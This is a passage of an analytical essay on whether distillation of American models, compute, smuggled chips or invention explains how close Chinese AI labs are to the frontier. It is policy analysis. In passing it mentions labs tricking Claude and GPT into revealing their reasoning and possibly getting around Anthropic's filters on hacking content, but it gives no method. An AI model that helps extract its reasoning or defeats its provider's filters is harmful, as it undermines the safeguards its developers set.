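A route narrows the gap only if it helps the side with less compute more than it helps the leader:

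new gap = old gap × leader's gain / trailing side's gain

A method that doubles both sides' efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged. The gap falls to fivefold if the method instead quadruples the trailing side's efficiency while doubling the leader's.

Epoch AI doubts that invention meets this condition. A company short of compute has a strong reason to look for ways to use less, and it loses less when a risky idea fails because its training runs are smaller. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the leading companies can pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI also credits OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

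Copying can be quick, because companies put more effort into reproducing something once another company has shown that it works. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If the leader's effective compute grows 41-fold a year, as Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress implies, it grows 2.5-fold in those three months. Leaders also copy from their followers, and open models make that easy.

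Distillation is more one-sided, since the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. A fourfold narrowing, for example, would leave the leader with a 2.5-fold advantage.

We can compare this guess with the relative efficiency of Chinese models, estimated at about 1.6 for 2026. If distillation contributes a factor of four, everything else about Chinese training is only 0.4 times as efficient as American training (1.6 / 4). If distillation contributes a factor of 1.5, the rest is about as efficient as American training. The true relative efficiency could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, so the data rule out neither factor. But if distillation contributes a factor of four, Chinese methods can be as good as American ones only if the true figure is near the top of that range.

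### Dividing the credit

Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the independent researcher Gavin Leech published a rough estimate of how much different factors had contributed to the model. In *America First*, mtslive uses this estimate to argue that much Chinese progress may depend on American models, but calls the argument speculative and doesn't know how confident Leech is in the estimate. *America First* also proposes that analysts estimate what proportion of each non-American model's abilities comes from public American models.

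In their December 2026 essay, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, the use of American models in research, purchased practice tasks for reinforcement learning, espionage and returning researchers. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and it is relatively fixable. Their division doesn't match Epoch AI's three routes. Smuggled chips, for example, add to training compute, not efficiency. A Chinese model could therefore derive much of its capability from the United States even if its developer hadn't copied a method or trained on anyone's outputs.

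Any division into shares runs into trouble when the causes strengthen one another. A good base model learns more from a teacher's answers, and a few good answers can get a model to the point where reinforcement learning starts to work. This invented example gives a company's effective compute with and without each kind of help:

| | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Without its own inventions | 1 | 1.5 |
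| With its own inventions | 2 | 6 |

Removing distillation from the finished model cuts effective compute threefold, which is 61% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Adding distillation before the inventions raises effective compute only 1.5-fold, or 23% of the gain. The inventions account for the remaining 39% or 77%, depending on the order. Game theorists often average over the possible orders to get the Shapley value, which is 42% for distillation. This is a fair way to share credit, but the threefold figure is the one that measures what the company would lose without its teacher model.

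### If American companies slowed down

tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would be if the United States couldn't reach a deal with China and American companies slowed down alone. They call this slowdown "pacing", which Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute spent on it, while companies continue to deploy AI. mtslive makes the hopeful case that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, slowing those models would slow China too, without a treaty. American companies might even keep their lead by releasing models more slowly while continuing to improve them internally.

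Knowing how much each kind of help contributed isn't enough to tell whether a slowdown would work, because a slowdown would affect each kind differently. Smuggled chips would keep running, but returning researchers would have fewer new methods to bring. American models already on sale would still be available for distillation, and would remain useful for it until Chinese models caught up with them.

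Suppose China is six months behind and distillation accounts for half of its progress. If American companies stopped improving their models, China might catch up in six months, rather than the 12 it would take at half speed, because it could still learn everything it lacks from the existing American models. Its progress would slow mainly after that, when there were no stronger models to learn from. If the companies also cut off access, catching up could take 12 months, or longer if China's reinforcement learning relied on American examples to get started.

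Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy their methods. A slowdown would give companies time to improve their security, which might also reduce what China obtains from the United States.

### The case that access explains the near parity

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese companies have excellent researchers but stay close to the frontier through two workarounds. They get American chips despite export controls, and they access American models, including for distillation and as research tools. The paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

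In the argument's favour, the two workarounds would supply what Chinese companies lack. These companies have fewer chips for training and for the experiments that lead to better methods and data. Foreign chips help with both, and a teacher model's answers replace some of the data work.

Anthropic thinks that closing both routes might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The formula for relative efficiency allows a rough check. If the leader's effective compute grows 41-fold a year, a six-month lead means a 6.4-fold gap in effective compute, a 12-month lead a 41-fold gap, and a 24-month lead a gap of about 1,700-fold. For the lead to grow from six months to 12, China's effective compute would have to fall by a factor of 6.4. Losing a fourfold saving from distillation and half its compute would reduce it eightfold, leaving China about 13 months behind. A 24-month lead would require a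 reduction of about 260-fold, far more than any published estimate of what distillation and smuggling contribute.

The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if distillation saves that much. But the forecast bundles chips and models, so it doesn't show how much either contributes alone. Anthropic notes that a company needs a minimum of compute to distil effectively, so each route partly depends on the other. Anthropic would also benefit from the policies it recommends.

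### The case that distillation matters less now

In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 conversation with Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, Lambert argues that distillation has become less important for the best Chinese developers. He says they still trick Claude and GPT models into revealing their reasoning, then fine-tune their own models on it before reinforcement learning. A few years ago, fine-tuning on a million such examples could bring a model very close to the frontier, but now most of the improvement comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Lambert thinks access to a stronger model may gain a company a few months in a particular subject.

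The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because the strongest American models can grade each attempt. Lambert replies that grading every attempt with a model like Claude Fable 5 would be slow and extremely expensive, because a large run involves millions of attempts (Thinking Machines reported roughly 20 to 40 million for one model).

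The cost of grading depends on how long the attempts are. At the prices given in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens. Reading 30 million attempts would then cost $6 million if each were 50,000 tokens long, and $60 million if each were 500,000. By comparison, renting 5,000 H100-class chips for three months at $2 an hour costs about $22 million. Grading every attempt would be affordable for short tasks but not for long ones. It would also take about as many requests as Alibaba's entire campaign against Claude, the largest that Anthropic has disclosed. A company could more easily grade a small sample, or use the stronger model's grades to train its own cheap judge, so Lambert's reply doesn't refute the argument.

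Lambert has two better arguments. The first is that researchers have repeatedly found that the strongest model isn't necessarily the best teacher. He says the best open collection of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, which is very old by the field's standards, and people have struggled to improve on it with newer models. If that is generally true, losing access to the latest Claude wouldn't hurt a Chinese company much. The second, from *How distillation is used today*, is that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, which removes the need to use Claude or GPT.

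Lambert and Brand also point out that if distillation were enough, anyone could match GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs. Few companies have come close. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common scale from Artificial Analysis and measures how many days before the release of a model's weights the first public closed model that was at least as good came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. Amazon could have used strong Chinese models as teachers, and it had far better access to chips than Moonshot. This is only suggestive, because Amazon may not have tried to learn from those models.

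Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, takes a middle position in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It credits Chinese developers with strong research and pre-training, but argues that distillation shortens the costly last step from a good base model to one near the frontier. This is compatible with much of Lambert's account, and the two differ mainly on how much of that last step a company can complete with reinforcement learning alone.

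### The case that compute decides

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. The best support for this is that China is roughly as far behind as its compute would put it. If China and the leading country had equally good methods and the leader's effective compute grew 41-fold a year, a sevenfold compute gap would put China 6.3 months behind and a tenfold gap would put it 7.4 months behind. The average gap on the ECI in early and mid-2026 was about six months. On this view, any help China gets from distillation makes up for other disadvantages.

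By the same reasoning, if the compute gap widened to twentyfold and nothing else changed, the lag should grow to almost ten months. If the lag stayed at six months, that would be evidence that China was gaining through better methods or access to American models.

Parrack extends the argument to research. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some steps must wait for others, so he estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. He expects compute to replace researchers as AI systems do more of the research, and this would make the compute advantage more valuable.

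But national totals can overstate the gap in training. Brand notes that Chinese companies have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use a larger share of their chips to build models. He and Lambert think Chinese companies obtained many more chips in the six to nine months before July 2026, through smuggling and foreign data centres. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, which Brand considers very likely true.

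Lambert and Epoch AI disagree mainly about how cheaply Chinese companies can turn money into good models, and less about the importance of compute. He has debated this with JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team and commented on its April analysis before publication. Lambert had expected the rising cost of training to widen the gap, and was surprised when it seemed to narrow. He is starting to think Chinese companies are more capital-efficient, perhaps because staff and computing cost less there, or because their researchers are better trained for this work. A Moonshot engineer also suggested to him that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier. In its analysis, Epoch AI instead expects the leading companies to have the best talent, and sees no reason for companies with less compute to find better methods faster.

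Lambert and Denain also differ on how soon AI will speed up its own development. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026) places Denain a step closer than Lambert to the faster scenarios. Denain thinks the public evidence is enough to take the possibility seriously, but is not strong evidence that progress is about to become self-sustaining. If progress did become self-sustaining, companies with enough chips to run many AI systems as researchers would have the advantage, and past capital efficiency would be a poor guide to the future.

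### Inventions that travel both ways

Chinese developers have invented useful methods, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token in a text, which it uses when processing later tokens. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and reconstructs the numbers from it as needed, which saves a great deal of memory. GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, saves compute by omitting the second network that the usual method trains to predict how well each attempt will do. Epoch AI cites both as signs of great research taste.

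Moonshot says in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that it built K3 on two of its own designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers defended the company by pointing to K3's technical advances and the lack of evidence for the US accusation of IP theft.

An invention doesn't necessarily raise relative efficiency by much. Latent attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run, which helps with answering questions and with reinforcement learning but adds little capability per operation of pre-training. Moonshot's work on the Muon optimiser is partly copying and partly invention, because Keller Jordan and other researchers outside Moonshot introduced Muon in 2024 and Moonshot then adapted it for very large models. The gain from Muon also seems to shrink as models grow.

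Once a company publishes a method, its rivals can use it too. mtslive writes that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models. Lambert finds that the training recipe for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 resembles the one for DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft trained separate specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their worked answers and then continued with more reinforcement learning. Microsoft could have arrived at this recipe independently. Closed companies rarely say which methods they use, so outsiders probably see only some of the methods that American companies take from Chinese ones.

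American developers also use Chinese models directly. Lambert says that companies fine-tuning open models for particular tasks have mostly started from Qwen and GLM, and that much academic research relies on small Qwen models. He has also heard from people who train models at American companies that Chinese models are hard to beat on the companies' internal tests. This is good evidence that the models are useful, and some evidence that they do well on more than public benchmarks, but it doesn't show where the models' abilities came from. If a Chinese developer distilled Claude and an American company then fine-tuned the result, some of Claude's abilities would have returned to the United States. Sequoia Capital suggests this may already be happening.

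### Matching a model that few people could use

Restricted models offer a way to separate distillation from the other causes. If Chinese companies depend on the outputs of the newest American models, they should take longer to match a model they can't use. The best test case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use from 7 April 2026. For comparison, Chinese models took 6.5 months on average to match earlier American records on the ECI.

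Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, also 6.5 months after Mythos Preview. It was level with Claude Fable 5.1 and clearly above Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis scale that Raschka uses. Fable 5's ECI is about the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did about as well on AISI's simulated networks as Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore caused no obvious delay.

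The test is imperfect because Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June, and from then on Moonshot could have learned from a model almost as good as Mythos Preview. Artificial Analysis also gives a lot of weight to programming and agent tasks, where Chinese models do best. scaling01 had projected that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on the ECI in late December, but K3.1 Pro's result is on a different scale, so it doesn't show whether that projection was too slow.

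The cyber result is more informative, since Anthropic's filters made Fable 5 a poor teacher of advanced hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot even reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. He also reports that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, where Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This supports Lambert's view that a good developer can now gain a lot without copying answers. But Moonshot may have found a way around the filters or trained on another company's model's answers. We also can't detect a delay of a month or two from a single restricted model, because ordinary lags range from about four months to over nine.

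### What happens when companies lose access

Another test would compare Chinese developers' lag before and after American companies cut off access to their models. If distillation saves a factor of four and the loss of access is complete, the lag should eventually grow by about four and a half months, assuming the leader's effective compute grows 41-fold a year. A change that large would be easy to see. If distillation saves a factor of only 1.5, the lag should grow by a little over a month, which would be too little to distinguish from noise. The best design would compare companies that lost access with companies that never relied on it. It would also compare skills at which the blocked model excels with other skills.

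Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Moonshot released K3 and K3.1 Pro after Anthropic's accusations of February 2026. These releases give no sign that Moonshot suffered, but they don't show that it could do without American models. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign began two months after those accusations, so determined companies could evidently still get access to Claude. A company that loses access can switch to GPT, purchased conversations or an open-weight model.

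A controlled experiment would avoid these problems. A developer could fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on answers from the latest Claude and the other on answers from an older open-weight model, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference in their performance would show how much access to the latest Claude helps. Brand calls the size of that difference an open question and doubts that anyone with the data will publish an answer, because publishing would reveal how they got the Claude outputs.

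### Faster Chinese progress since autumn 2025

Large-scale distillation might also show up as a sudden acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than the American ones since some time between August and October 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai also had higher peak rates of improvement than the American companies, which wouldn't be expected if they were simply following the same path a few months later.

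Part of the explanation could have been that the index has a maximum score, which slows down whoever is ahead. scaling01 corrected for this and still found the difference. The post lists several other possible causes:

- Following is easier than leading, because the leader shows which directions work.
- Reinforcement learning can readily improve the skills that the index measures.
- Distillation became more common or more effective.
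- Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, so choosing them exaggerates the national trend.
- The period may be a lucky one, with few models in it.

The timing also fits other changes. Brand and Lambert date the influx of chips to roughly the same months, and think that Chinese companies have also begun to buy more training data and practice tasks. Many of the developers were new. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observes that some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success and took about six months to approach the best open models. New entrants often improve quickly while they adopt methods that others already published.

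The acceleration also seems to be missing from the ECI, where scaling01 estimates that Z.ai gains 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and at least 18 for Anthropic. A general improvement in Chinese methods should have appeared on both indices. The difference suggests that Chinese companies gained mainly in programming and agent tasks, which make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. Distillation could produce that pattern if companies used Claude mostly for such tasks, but so could reinforcement learning aimed at the same skills. scaling01 suspects a combination of all the listed causes.
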